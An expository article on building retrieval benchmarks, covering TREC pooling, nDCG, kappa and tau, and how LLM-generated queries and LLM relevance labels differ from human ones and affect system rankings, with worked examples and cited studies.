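# LLM-generated queries and relevance labels in retrieval benchmarks: where label errors come from and how to check them

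## How a retrieval benchmark is built and scored

Information retrieval systems find the documents in a large collection that answer someone's question. They include web search engines and the components that fetch source material for chatbots. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, each of which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels recording which documents answer which query. People used to write the queries and assign the labels, but since about 2022 large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, have done a growing share of both jobs because they are faster and far cheaper. Whether the resulting benchmarks still rank search systems correctly depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on which ones.

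### From Cranfield to TREC

The method goes back to the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to learn which ways of indexing documents worked best. His experiment used 1,400 documents and 225 requests (Voorhees, 2007, *TREC*). Each of the 315,000 document-request pairs had a relevance label. Anyone could then run a new retrieval technique over the same documents and count how many relevant documents it returned, without recruiting searchers again. Such a set of documents, information needs and relevance labels is called a test collection.

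Soboroff (2024), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has built many of these collections, lists the method's assumptions in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The method assumes that the documents and the needs stay fixed. It also assumes that a document is relevant if it is on the topic, whatever else the searcher has already read, so a fifth copy of the same news story counts as much as the first. Finally, it assumes that one assessor's labels can stand for everybody's, although people often disagree about relevance. These assumptions are not very realistic, but the usual defence, which appears in the slides of NIST's *Evaluation*, is that a test collection serves only to compare systems. Its scores have relative meaning, and an odd label does harm only if it changes which system scores higher.

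Voorhees writes that by 1990 research groups were using different data and measures, and the operators of commercial search services doubted that results on such small collections would carry over to their own. In 1991 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency asked NIST for a much larger collection. NIST proposed a workshop to go with it, which became the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), held every year since 1992. TREC's organisers hand out documents and information needs, research teams send back what their systems found, and NIST's assessors label the results. A run is the ranked results that one system returns for all the queries.

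TREC traditionally writes out each information need at some length. The search system receives the title, which is a few words long. The assessor also gets a description of what the searcher has in mind, and often a narrative with further criteria for what counts as relevant. According to *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), the extra text is meant to make assessors agree more and to keep the number of relevant documents down.

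A query from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, shows what can go wrong without a narrative. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes the query "what steps should individuals take to dispose of their electronic devices?" and a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs. The NIST assessor marked the document irrelevant, but GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave it the top grade. A narrative could have settled in one line whether a light bulb is an electronic device, but the track's queries were bare questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Many newer collections also lack narratives. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the narratives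 of older TREC topics average about 65 words, while the queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track average eight words and have neither description nor narrative.

TREC's standard collections hold 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which makes at least 40 million topic-document pairs, too many to label. A random sample of them would contain almost no relevant documents, so NIST uses pooling. For each topic, it merges the top results of every run, usually the first 100, and the assessor labels only the documents in that pool. Because the runs come from systems designed to rank relevant documents first, the pool should contain enough of them to compare the systems fairly. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

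Pools stay manageable because different runs return many of the same passages. The 2024 RAG track pooled each run's top 20 passages for a query, across 77 runs. Without any overlap, each query's pool would have held 1,540 passages. The pools for queries labelled entirely by hand held 332 on average, out of a collection of 113.5 million.

Counting unlabelled documents as irrelevant also makes a collection reusable, because researchers can score next year's system against this year's labels. The score is fair to the new system only if few relevant documents lie outside the pool. According to slides from CLEF (2020), a European evaluation forum, this condition gets harder to meet as collections grow, because a pool of fixed depth no longer reaches past the many documents that contain the topic's own words.

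### Grades and nDCG

Early TREC labels marked each document as either relevant or not relevant. Under the rule quoted in *Test Collections*, a set of UMBC lecture slides, a document was relevant if it contained anything one would use in a report on the topic, so a single pertinent sentence was enough. In *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) objected that labeling documents this way could hide the difference between an excellent retrieval technique and a sloppy one.

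Many collections now use four grades. In the 2024 RAG track, a passage got 0 if it had nothing to do with the query and 1 if it seemed related but contained no part of an answer. It got 2 if it contained a partial or complete answer, even one that was unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it contained a partial or complete answer and was dedicated to the query. The largest difference is between grades 1 and 2, because only passages graded 2 or higher answer any part of the query.

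The measure that Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed for such grades is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It rests on two ideas: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and any document is worth less the further down the list it stands, because the searcher may never get that far. If *g*ᵢ is the grade of the document at rank *i*, the discounted cumulative gain of the first *k* results is

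DCG@*k* = *g*₁/log₂(2) + *g*₂/log₂(3) + … + *g*ₖ/log₂(*k* + 1)

The original paper divided by log₂(*i*) from rank 2 onwards, which gives the first two ranks equal weight. The version above, now the usual one, does not. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering, the ideal DCG, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

nDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* / ideal DCG@*k*

Another query from the RAG track is "what is vicarious trauma and how can it be coped with?" In the following example, a system returns five passages for this query, with invented grades.

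| Rank | Grade | log₂(rank + 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to 4.32. Suppose also that the pool for this query contains one passage of grade 3, two of grade 2 and one of grade 1. The ideal order is then 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, with a DCG of 5.69, and the system's nDCG@5 is 4.32/5.69 = 0.76. The system loses points because its best passage is ranked second and one of the grade-2 passages is missing. Swapping its top two passages would raise the score to 0.82.

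Now suppose that no assessor judged the passage at rank 3. It got a zero because it was outside the pool, and a person who read it would have given it a 2. With that label, the ideal DCG rises to 6.51, the system's DCG rises to 5.32, and the score is again 0.82. The missing label lowers this system's score about as much as ranking its two best passages in the wrong order. A run's final score is the average over all queries, and systems are ranked by these averages.

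### What labels cost, and where language models come in

Labelling is the expensive part of building a benchmark. Soboroff reports that a typical TREC track keeps six contractors busy for two to four weeks, and that someone must also train them, monitor them and write their software. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) adds that this typically produces a few tens of labelled queries. Much of the work is reading. The pools for all 301 queries of the 2024 RAG track contained about 108,000 passages. NIST's assessors labelled 27 queries by hand and another 62 after a model had screened the pools.

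The rest of the cost depends on who reads the documents. At TREC, the person who labels a pool is traditionally the one who created the topic and so knows what it was meant to cover. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for assessors who had the information need themselves and know the subject. Everyone else, from hired experts to crowd workers, is a third party who has to guess what someone else wanted. Third parties are cheaper and easier to find. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues describe the usual trade-off in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*. A search company needs more labels than its best annotators can produce, so it buys the rest cheaply, and the errors in those labels carry over into its scores.

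A language model is one more third party, at a small fraction of the price. It can enter the process at two points.

A language model can write a benchmark's queries, assign its relevance labels, or do both. To write a query, the model typically reads a passage from the collection, called the source passage, and produces a question that the passage answers. This is called a synthetic query because it doesn't come from a real searcher. A model that assigns labels is called an LLM judge. It is given a query, a document and the definitions of the grades, and it returns a number. The 2024 RAG track used a model only for labelling. Its 301 queries came from Bing users, and GPT-4o labelled the pool of documents for each one. Keller and colleagues observe that when models do both jobs, the whole evaluation could run without people. A bad query makes the benchmark test something that no searcher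 wants, while a bad label gives systems the wrong score on a query that may be sound.

### Comparing labels and comparing rankings

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compares two ways that researchers check an LLM judge against people. One is to compare the LLM's labels with human labels document by document, and the other is to compare the system rankings that the two sets of labels produce.

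For labels, the commonest statistic is probably Cohen's kappa (κ). A plain percentage of agreement flatters the labeller, because irrelevant documents are usually the majority and two people who both say "irrelevant" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which the two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose a person and a model label 100 documents as relevant or irrelevant. Both label 20 relevant and 60 irrelevant, the model alone labels 15 relevant, and the person alone labels 5 relevant, so *p*ₒ = 0.80. In total, the person labels 25 documents relevant and the model 35, so *p*ₑ = 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.575, and κ = 0.225/0.425 = 0.53. A labeller that called every document irrelevant would agree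 with this person 75% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. On a four-grade scale, a 2 in place of a 3 counts the same as a 0 in place of a 3, so some researchers use a weighted version that penalises near misses less. Kappa also doesn't show whether the model's labels tend to be too high or too low. In the example, the model's label was higher than the person's in 15 of the 20 disagreements, which can't be inferred from the kappa of 0.53.

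For rankings the usual statistic is Kendall's tau (τ). Take every possible pair of systems and check whether both sets of labels put the two in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs and no ties, Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, give

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) = 1 − 2*D* / (*C* + *D*)

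so the share of pairs in a different order, *D*/(*C* + *D*), is (1 − τ)/2. Upadhyay and colleagues report a tau of 0.89 between the ranking of runs under GPT-4o's labels and the ranking under NIST's manual ones, with nDCG@20 as the measure. Then (1 − 0.89)/2 = 0.055, or 5.5% of pairs. Among 77 runs there are 2,926 pairs, so about 160 of them change order.

Whether 160 swaps is a lot depends on where in the ranking they occur, because someone choosing a search system cares mainly about the top. Thomas and colleagues point out that tau counts a swap between the two worst systems as much as a swap between the two best, and doesn't account for the size of the disagreement.

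### Random and systematic errors

Two sets of labels can have the same kappa but affect the ranking very differently, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Random errors, such as an assessor occasionally pressing the wrong key, affect all systems alike and largely cancel out over many queries, though they make small differences between systems harder to detect. Systematic errors are biased in one direction and depend on something in the query or the document. If a labeller tends to accept any passage that repeats the query's words, systems that return many such passages gain on the others. Collecting more labels from the same source reduces random error but not systematic error. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) studied the effect of significant, systematic errors by some human assessors in a TREC track.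 Averages were robust to the errors, but the ranking of systems could change substantially.

Even a bias that favours no particular kind of document can do this. If every grade for the vicarious trauma query is raised by one, with 3 as the ceiling, the system that scored 0.76 now scores 0.87. The system with its top two passages in the better order, which previously scored 0.82, also scores 0.87, because the labels no longer separate a good passage from the best one. The choice of measure matters too. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of LLM labels on a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, found the labels too generous but still usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10. They were inadequate for P@10, the share of relevant documents among the first ten.

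## How language models write benchmark queries, and how these differ from real ones

Language models write most synthetic queries from a source passage that answers them, so the benchmark gains a query and a relevant document in one step. Many of the differences between synthetic and real queries arise because the model is given the answer before it writes the query, whereas a person searching doesn't know what the answer will look like.

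### From passage to query

The best-documented case is TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, which tested search over 138 million web passages. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the track's organisers made its synthetic queries, and *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompts.

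The organisers drew 1,000 passages at random. Text cut out of a web page often makes no sense alone. For example, no one could write a sensible query from a passage that begins "she then completed her first novel" and doesn't include the novelist's name. So the organisers had GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, rate each passage from 0 to 100 on how clear it would be to someone who saw nothing else of the page. They dropped the 14.6% that scored below 50, and another 8.9% for which GPT-4 returned an error or malformed output. The filter was rough, since a bare list of people with the surname Stein got 90, as did a clear paragraph about scores on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Some computer instructions about file permissions got 30.

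Two models then wrote queries from the remaining passages. GPT-4 wrote one per passage. It was prompted to write the query a user would issue to find the passage, and to consider whether the passage answers the query fully and whether any other passage could. A version of T5, a much smaller Google model, wrote 100 queries per passage after being trained on real Bing queries and the passages that answer them. The organisers picked 250 of the T5 queries that matched a sample of real queries from 2022 in length and the number of query words that also occur in the passage. They added GPT-4's queries for the same 250 passages and 200 real queries from Bing.

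Finally, NIST's assessors reviewed part of this set. They rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages to make a good test.

| TREC 2023 queries | Real | T5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the assessors | 147 | 48 | 49 |
| Kept | 51 | 13 | 18 |
| Average length in words | 5.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Passages graded 2 or 3, per query | 56.0 | 40.5 | 39.3 |
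| Passages graded 1, per query | 64.2 | 31.2 | 38.6 |

The assessors rejected about two-thirds of both the synthetic and the real queries. They kept 27% of the T5 queries, 37% of the GPT-4 queries and 35% of the real ones, but there were too few queries for these differences to mean much. The assessors were selecting queries that work in a benchmark, so their decisions don't show whether anyone would ever have typed the synthetic ones.

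Later users of such queries may skip the review. For *SynDL* (2024), Rahmani, Wang and colleagues gathered 1,988 queries from five years of the track and had GPT-4 label the passages. They included all 500 synthetic queries from 2023, although the assessors had approved only 31 of them.

A model can also work from queries instead of passages. The organisers of TREC's 2025 RAG track wanted long, many-sided requests like those people now give to AI research tools. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that such requests were not readily available and were cumbersome to write by hand. The organisers therefore used an automated process to merge clusters of related short queries into 105 narratives of two or three sentences each. The search systems receive the whole narrative as their query. One cluster included "Are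 professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?" The resulting narrative opens with "I'm interested in sports' societal impact" and goes on to pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training, mindset and the popularity of different sports.

Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1, then split each narrative into at most ten sub-narratives, and people reviewed the lists and edited them where necessary. The sports narrative has nine. A passage gets a grade of 2 if it covers one sub-narrative, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers four or more, so the way a model divides the request directly affects the labels.

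With this method, the model has no source passage to copy from. But the collection may not contain an answer, and the narrative combines questions that may have come from different people. One person probably would not want all nine answers about sports at once.

### Length

GPT-4's queries in the 2023 set are, on average, nearly twice as long as real ones. The shortest has six words, while the shortest real query has two. T5's queries are close to the real average only because the organisers selected them for length.

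Queries written by newer models still differ from real ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents with Google's Gemini Notebook, and collected 322 queries from students through a survey. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' queries. A typical synthetic question asked, in a full sentence, which administrative conditions apply to students who want to register for the next semester. The students' own queries were more like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?"

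The difference in length was even larger on Autotrader UK, a car marketplace. For *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 118,098 car searches. These averaged 17.6 words, while 15,304 real queries from the site averaged 4.8. Nearly half of the real queries had one or two words, such as "electric corsa", compared with fewer than 1% of the synthetic ones.

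Synthetic queries are long partly because they almost always start from a fully specified need, and people also write long queries when they are given one. The same researchers recruited nine people to write car searches, which averaged 14.3 words. Most of these searches came from sessions in which the writer saw a card describing a buyer's situation. When people made up their own search without a card, the average was 9.5 words.

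Synthetic queries also differ from real ones in word choice. People typing into a search box leave out words the engine doesn't need, so "the" is less common in real queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the TREC 2023 queries, "the" makes up 5.6% of the words in synthetic queries and 2.4% in real ones, where the most common word is "what".

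### Copied wording and keyword search

A model that writes a query from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which can favour keyword search. BM25, the classic keyword method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval, the main alternative, uses a neural network to turn the query and the document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. It can therefore match a query to a passage that says the same thing in different words.

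For the GRE passage above, a model might write "what is the score range for GRE verbal and quantitative reasoning", while a student might type "is 155 good gre" (both queries are invented). The model's query shares six content words with the passage, some of them rare in the collection, so BM25 will rank the passage near the top. The student's query shares only "gre", but dense retrieval can help because the passage is about what scores mean. A benchmark full of queries like the model's will make BM25 look better than it would be for students.

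Kucia and Gawlik saw this happen when they compared dense retrieval alone with a hybrid of dense retrieval and BM25, using the same embeddings and database. They measured the share of queries for which the right page appeared in the top five results. Adding BM25 raised this share from 0.849 to 0.896 on the synthetic questions, but on the students' queries it went from 0.545 to 0.527, a difference of three queries out of 165. The hybrid also took 2.7 seconds per query instead of 1.6. A team that relied on the synthetic questions would have chosen the slower system without improving results for its users.

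Results are harder to interpret when a benchmark has no real queries for comparison. In *FormBench* (2026), which tests search in formulation patents with queries generated from passages, BM25 scored an nDCG@10 of 0.375. The best embedding model without extra training on the task scored 0.232, and OpenAI's large embedding model scored only 0.009. The paper attributes BM25's strength to the wording that generated queries are likely to share with their passages, but it also notes that keyword search often beats untuned neural systems on specialised text. Cho and Lee's *RARE* (2026) got the opposite result on patents, using questions that GPT-5 wrote from single facts a model had extracted from the documents. BM25 found 76% of the required information in its top ten results, while OpenAI's large embedding model found 82%. The source of the queries is evidently only one of several factors that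 decide which method does better.

Synthetic queries can also make keyword search look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared real searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia with queries that GPT-5.2 had written from its articles. Visitors mostly type the name of a topic, such as "human anatomy", which BM25 can match directly to an article. The synthetic queries used broader vocabulary and shared fewer words with the articles. A hybrid of BM25 and dense retrieval returned sources for 72% of real queries, while searching with a hypothetical answer drafted by a language model returned sources for 86%. On synthetic queries in keyword style, the gap between the two methods grew from 14 points to 33. These percentages count only whether a system returned any sources, which is a weaker test than relevance labels.

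Some benchmark builders try to remove copied wording. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) discarded generated questions that shared long strings of words with their evidence, paraphrased the rest, and measured how often BM25 ranked a correct passage first. The rate was low, though higher than the 22.7% on QASPER, a set of questions written by people. This check is easy and worth doing, but a low rate alone is ambiguous because BM25 will also fail on questions that are garbled or paired with the wrong passage. Comparing the rate with that of real queries on the same documents would be more informative.

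### Answers in the query

A generated query can also contain knowledge that the searcher is still looking for. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a collection of 100 topics, each with a short backstory explaining why someone is searching. In one, a friend has returned from Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease and is worried about symptoms. For each topic, dozens of crowd workers had read the backstory and written the query they would type, such as "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model given the same backstory wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which includes a disease name that a searcher would know only after doing much of the research.

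The researchers generated 77,004 queries with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.4. They flagged a term if no crowd worker had used it, the backstory didn't support it, and it was prominent in at least two relevant documents. They excluded general words. Flagged terms made up 7.4% of the remaining terms and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics.

Most of this leakage came from what the models already knew about the subject, not from documents they were shown. The share was 6.8% with only the backstory and a plain prompt, 8.0% when the prompt included excerpts from relevant documents, and 10.2% when it included a list of those documents' most characteristic terms. Removing the source passage would therefore solve only part of the problem. More capable models did not do better. GPT-5.4 used a flagged term in 37% of its queries, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1.

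The automatic flags overstate the problem somewhat. Three people checked 220 flagged terms and judged that 45.5% would have required research, or 68.2% if terms known from personal experience are included. Language models were poor substitutes for these checkers. The models agreed well with one another, but they classified as common knowledge 16% to 32% of the terms that people had marked as needing research.

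An instruction to avoid unsupported terms cut the share of queries with a flagged term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Choosing among finished queries worked much better. With several hundred candidates per topic, 99 of 100 topics had at least one query without a flagged term, and with five candidates per topic, 95 did.

The effect of leaked answers on scores is less clear. Deleting the flagged terms from the queries that contained them lowered nDCG@10 by 0.066, more than deleting the same number of other words. But the density of flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in scores across all queries. Leaked answers are good evidence that a particular query is unrealistic, but a poor predictor of how far off a benchmark's scores will be.

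### Fewer answers, less vagueness, narrower needs

Synthetic queries have fewer relevant documents than real ones. In the TREC 2023 set, assessors found an average of 56 passages that at least partly answered a real query, and about 40 for a synthetic one. The gap was larger for passages that were related to the query but didn't answer it. GPT-4's prompt partly explains the difference, because it steered the model towards queries that only one passage could answer. GPT-4 mostly failed to write such queries, so a benchmark that counted only the source passage as relevant would miss nearly all of the 39 passages that answer a typical GPT-4 query.

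Synthetic queries can also be ambiguous because they depend on the passage they were written from. If a passage mentions "the second solution", a model may ask why the second solution was better, which means nothing to anyone who hasn't seen the passage. The GPT-4 filter on passages was meant to prevent this. Yet synthetic queries tend to lack the ordinary ambiguity of human questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared questions generated by GPT-4o with human questions on four datasets. In a dataset of deliberately ambiguous questions, a person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, which had six in 1936 and 38 in 2016. For the same dataset, GPT-4o asked which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. The top-ranked passage was usually enough to answer the synthetic questions, but human questions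 more often needed several passages, so a benchmark made of synthetic questions understates the benefit of retrieving more.

Synthetic queries can cover more documents than real ones but fewer kinds of need. Kucia and Gawlik's synthetic questions drew on 165 pages and documents, while the students' questions drew on 53. A quarter of the students' answerable queries led to one page, the academic calendar. The calendar was a category found only among the students' queries, while questions about theses were five times as common in the synthetic set. Generating more questions would have added few categories, since a random 165 of the 1,851 synthetic questions already covered 93% of the categories that the full set reached.

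Almost half of the students' queries had no answer on any static page, often because they needed live or personal information. A question written from a document always has an answer, so a synthetic benchmark can't test what a system does when it should return no answer.

### Higher scores

Systems usually score higher on synthetic queries. In the Warsaw study, they ranked the right page in the top five for 82% to 90% of synthetic questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' queries. Even the lower range overstates how well the systems matched pages to questions, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 55% on the students' queries. Van Elburg and colleagues also found that systems did consistently worse on human questions.

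The TREC 2023 data are less uniform. Rahmani and colleagues (2025) estimated that runs scored 0.059 higher in nDCG on GPT-4's queries than on the others, after adjusting for length, difficulty and type of system. They describe T5's queries as easier than real ones too, but Craswell and colleagues, using human labels, report that T5's queries tended to be harder for every type of system. Thirteen T5 queries are too few to settle the disagreement. Still, it seems that "synthetic" is too broad a category here, and that a small model with queries selected to resemble real ones behaves differently from GPT-4 without that constraint.

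If all scores rose by the same amount, the ranking of systems would not change, but the scores would still mislead anyone who uses them to predict how often users will find what they need.

### How well automatic filters work

Experts are expensive, so most builders have a model screen the queries. Cho and Lee's procedure is one of the stricter ones, and they had people check it. Their questions come from financial reports, US law and patents. GPT-5 writes several candidate questions from the same facts, and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, rejects those that fail any of five criteria. Each question must make sense without the document, not give away the answer, require all the chosen facts and no others, be clear, and have a definite answer in those facts.

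Eight researchers in language technology then judged 480 of the filters' decisions, 240 by an earlier filter on the facts and 240 by the filter on the questions. For each filter, half the items had passed and half had failed.

| Filter | Passed, and people agreed | Passed, but flawed | Rejected, and people agreed | Rejected, but sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 112 | 8 | 69 | 51 |
| Questions | 108 | 12 | 61 | 59 |

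Of the 120 questions that passed in Cho and Lee's sample, 12 (10%) were flawed, though with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. The rate in the final benchmark may be somewhat lower, because a further step ranks the surviving candidates and keeps the best. Cho and Lee emphasise a figure of 4.2%, which is the 20 flawed items that passed as a share of all 480 items, but half of the 480 were rejects, which never reach the benchmark.

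They also report that the question filter caught 83.6% of flawed questions. That figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of passed and rejected questions. With the same error rates in each group, the filter would catch about 56% of flawed questions if it normally rejected a fifth of candidates, and about 95% if it rejected four-fifths.

About half of the rejected questions were sound. Cho and Lee accept this because they think losing good questions is better than keeping bad ones, and new candidates are easy to generate. The loss is harmless only if the rejected questions resemble the ones kept, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025), which concerns training data, one automatic filter kept 56,000 human-written queries and 96,000 to 98,000 synthetic ones, and rejected the human-written queries at a much higher rate.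 Some benchmark builders keep a question only if searching with it retrieves its source passage, which removes hard questions along with broken ones. Filtering for clear, complete, easily matched questions will make a benchmark even less like what people type.

### Personas, query logs and several documents

One response to monotonous queries is to tell the language model whom to imitate. Ventirozos and colleagues tried nine prompts, which added personality traits, typical adjectives, British demographic profiles or grammatical forms, alone or in some combinations. They took the content of the queries, such as a make, a model and a maximum price, from Autotrader search logs, so the mix of needs followed real demand and the language model supplied only the wording.

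Prompts that specified only personality traits added almost no variety in wording and brought the queries no closer to real ones than a plain prompt did. Instructions about grammar, such as asking for a noun phrase or a telegraphic fragment, did bring them closer. Combining grammar and personality gave the best match. Overall, the synthetic queries were still more than three times as long as real ones.

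The shorter queries sometimes left out part of the original search. The researchers trained smaller models to turn queries back into search filters, then had three language models examine the 927 queries that all of these smaller models got wrong. The panel judged 37% of them unfaithful to the original search, most often because a constraint was missing. The share was 38% to 42% with grammar instructions and 28% with personality alone. A typical omission is the word "under", which makes a price a maximum. Real users often drop such words, and 83% of the queries on the live site had none. In a benchmark, though, the labels would still reflect the maximum price that the query no longer mentions, so a more natural query can have less accurate labels.

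Questions built from several documents should be harder to answer by matching one passage's wording. Cho and Lee combined up to four facts per question. They note that as the number of facts rises, some questions turn into lists that are logically valid but nothing like what a person would ask. The sports narrative from TREC 2025 has the same flaw, although it came from queries rather than documents.

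### How synthetic queries rank systems

Despite these differences, synthetic queries can rank systems in much the same order as real ones. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues ranked 31 systems from the TREC 2023 track on the 51 real queries and again on the 31 synthetic ones, using labels from NIST's assessors both times. Kendall's tau was 0.815, so the two sets of queries ordered 43 of the 465 pairs of systems differently. The track overview gives a slightly higher tau of 0.849. GPT-4's queries slightly favored systems built on GPT models, but this had little effect on the order.

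This is encouraging, but 31 queries is a small sample. Two sets of real queries of this size would also rank some pairs of systems differently, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how many of the 43 swaps are due to the queries being synthetic. The systems came from only four research groups, and several were near-copies of one another. They also differed widely in quality, with nDCG@10 between 0.24 and 0.70 across the track's passage runs, and almost any reasonable set of queries will separate a very good system from a very bad one. Finally, the 31 queries had survived expert review, so the result is little evidence about the 469 that had not.

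A second track, TREC's 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track, produced a similar figure with more queries. It covers searches by people who remember a good deal about something but not its name. Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, each wrote 150 queries from summaries of Wikipedia pages. To limit leakage, the prompt required a vague forum post of about 200 words that avoids the name, describes things indirectly and is hard for search engines. Across 32 runs, the ranking on these queries agreed with the ranking on 172 real forum posts about films at a tau of 0.847. NIST's assessors also wrote 150 queries, prompted by pictures of people, places and films whose names they couldn't recall. The ranking on the assessors' queries agreed less well with the ranking on the forum posts, at 0.703,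 so queries written by people are not automatically more realistic. Here too, the runs' scores varied widely, from zero to 0.68.

Agreement is less dependable when the systems perform similarly or differ in other ways. Van Elburg and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between synthetic and human questions when they compared four retrieval settings of one chatbot. When they kept the retrieval fixed and changed the language model that wrote the answers, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. These figures are rough because swapping two systems in a ranking of four or five changes tau a lot. But a team choosing a search system is typically comparing just a handful of good candidates, and in Warsaw the synthetic questions favoured a hybrid that gave students no better results.

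## Relevant documents that the benchmark fails to label

In the TREC 2023 data, systems ranked similarly on synthetic and real queries, but NIST's assessors had first labelled a pool of passages for every query. Many benchmark builders skip that step. The source passage answers the query, so they already have one relevant label, and the quickest way to finish the benchmark is to count every other passage as irrelevant.

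A typical synthetic query in the TREC data had about 40 passages that at least partly answered it. A benchmark that labels only one passage per query as relevant would turn nearly all of these into false negatives, meaning relevant documents treated as irrelevant.

### How a missing label reverses a comparison

Suppose the source passage and a passage from another website answer a query equally well. System A ranks the other passage first and the source passage second. System B ranks the source passage first and misses the other. A relevant passage has a grade of 1.

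If only the source passage has a label, the ideal DCG is 1 and system A's DCG is 1/log₂(3) = 0.63. If both passages have labels, the ideal DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. System A reaches this ideal, so its nDCG is 1, while system B's nDCG is 1/1.63 = 0.61.

| System | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | nDCG, one label | nDCG, both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Other good passage | Source passage | 0.63 | 1.00 |
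| B | Source passage | Irrelevant passage | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The effect grows with the number of good passages. If 40 passages answered the query equally well, a perfect system would rank all 40 first, in arbitrary order. The source passage would be in the top ten a quarter of the time, and the system's average nDCG@10 would be 0.11.

Missing labels systematically favor keyword search over dense retrieval. An LLM-generated query tends to reuse the wording of its source passage, which helps keyword search rank that passage high. A dense retrieval system may rank a differently worded answer just as high, but it gets no credit if that answer is unlabeled.

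### Rankings based on source passages alone

In their 2024 study of the TREC 2023 track, Rahmani and colleagues measured the harm to system rankings. They ranked 31 systems on the synthetic queries with three different sets of labels and compared each ranking with the one from real queries and NIST's labels.

| Labels for the synthetic queries | Kendall's tau | Pairs in a different order, out of 465 |
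|---|---|---|
| Source passages only | 0.157 | 196 |
| GPT-4 | 0.857 | 33 |
| NIST's assessors | 0.815 | 43 |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 232 pairs, so the ranking from source passages alone was not much better than chance. Using GPT-4's labels corrected the ranking, although they agreed only modestly with the assessors' labels on individual passages (a kappa of 0.26). Many rough labels per query were much more useful than one reliable label. GPT-4's labels had an advantage of only ten pairs over NIST's, which doesn't show that GPT-4 labels better than people do.

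GPT-4 labelled the same passages the assessors had labelled, a pool drawn from the top ten results of each run. Someone building a benchmark from only a collection and a language model has no such pool, and needs to run a varied set of retrieval systems to get one.

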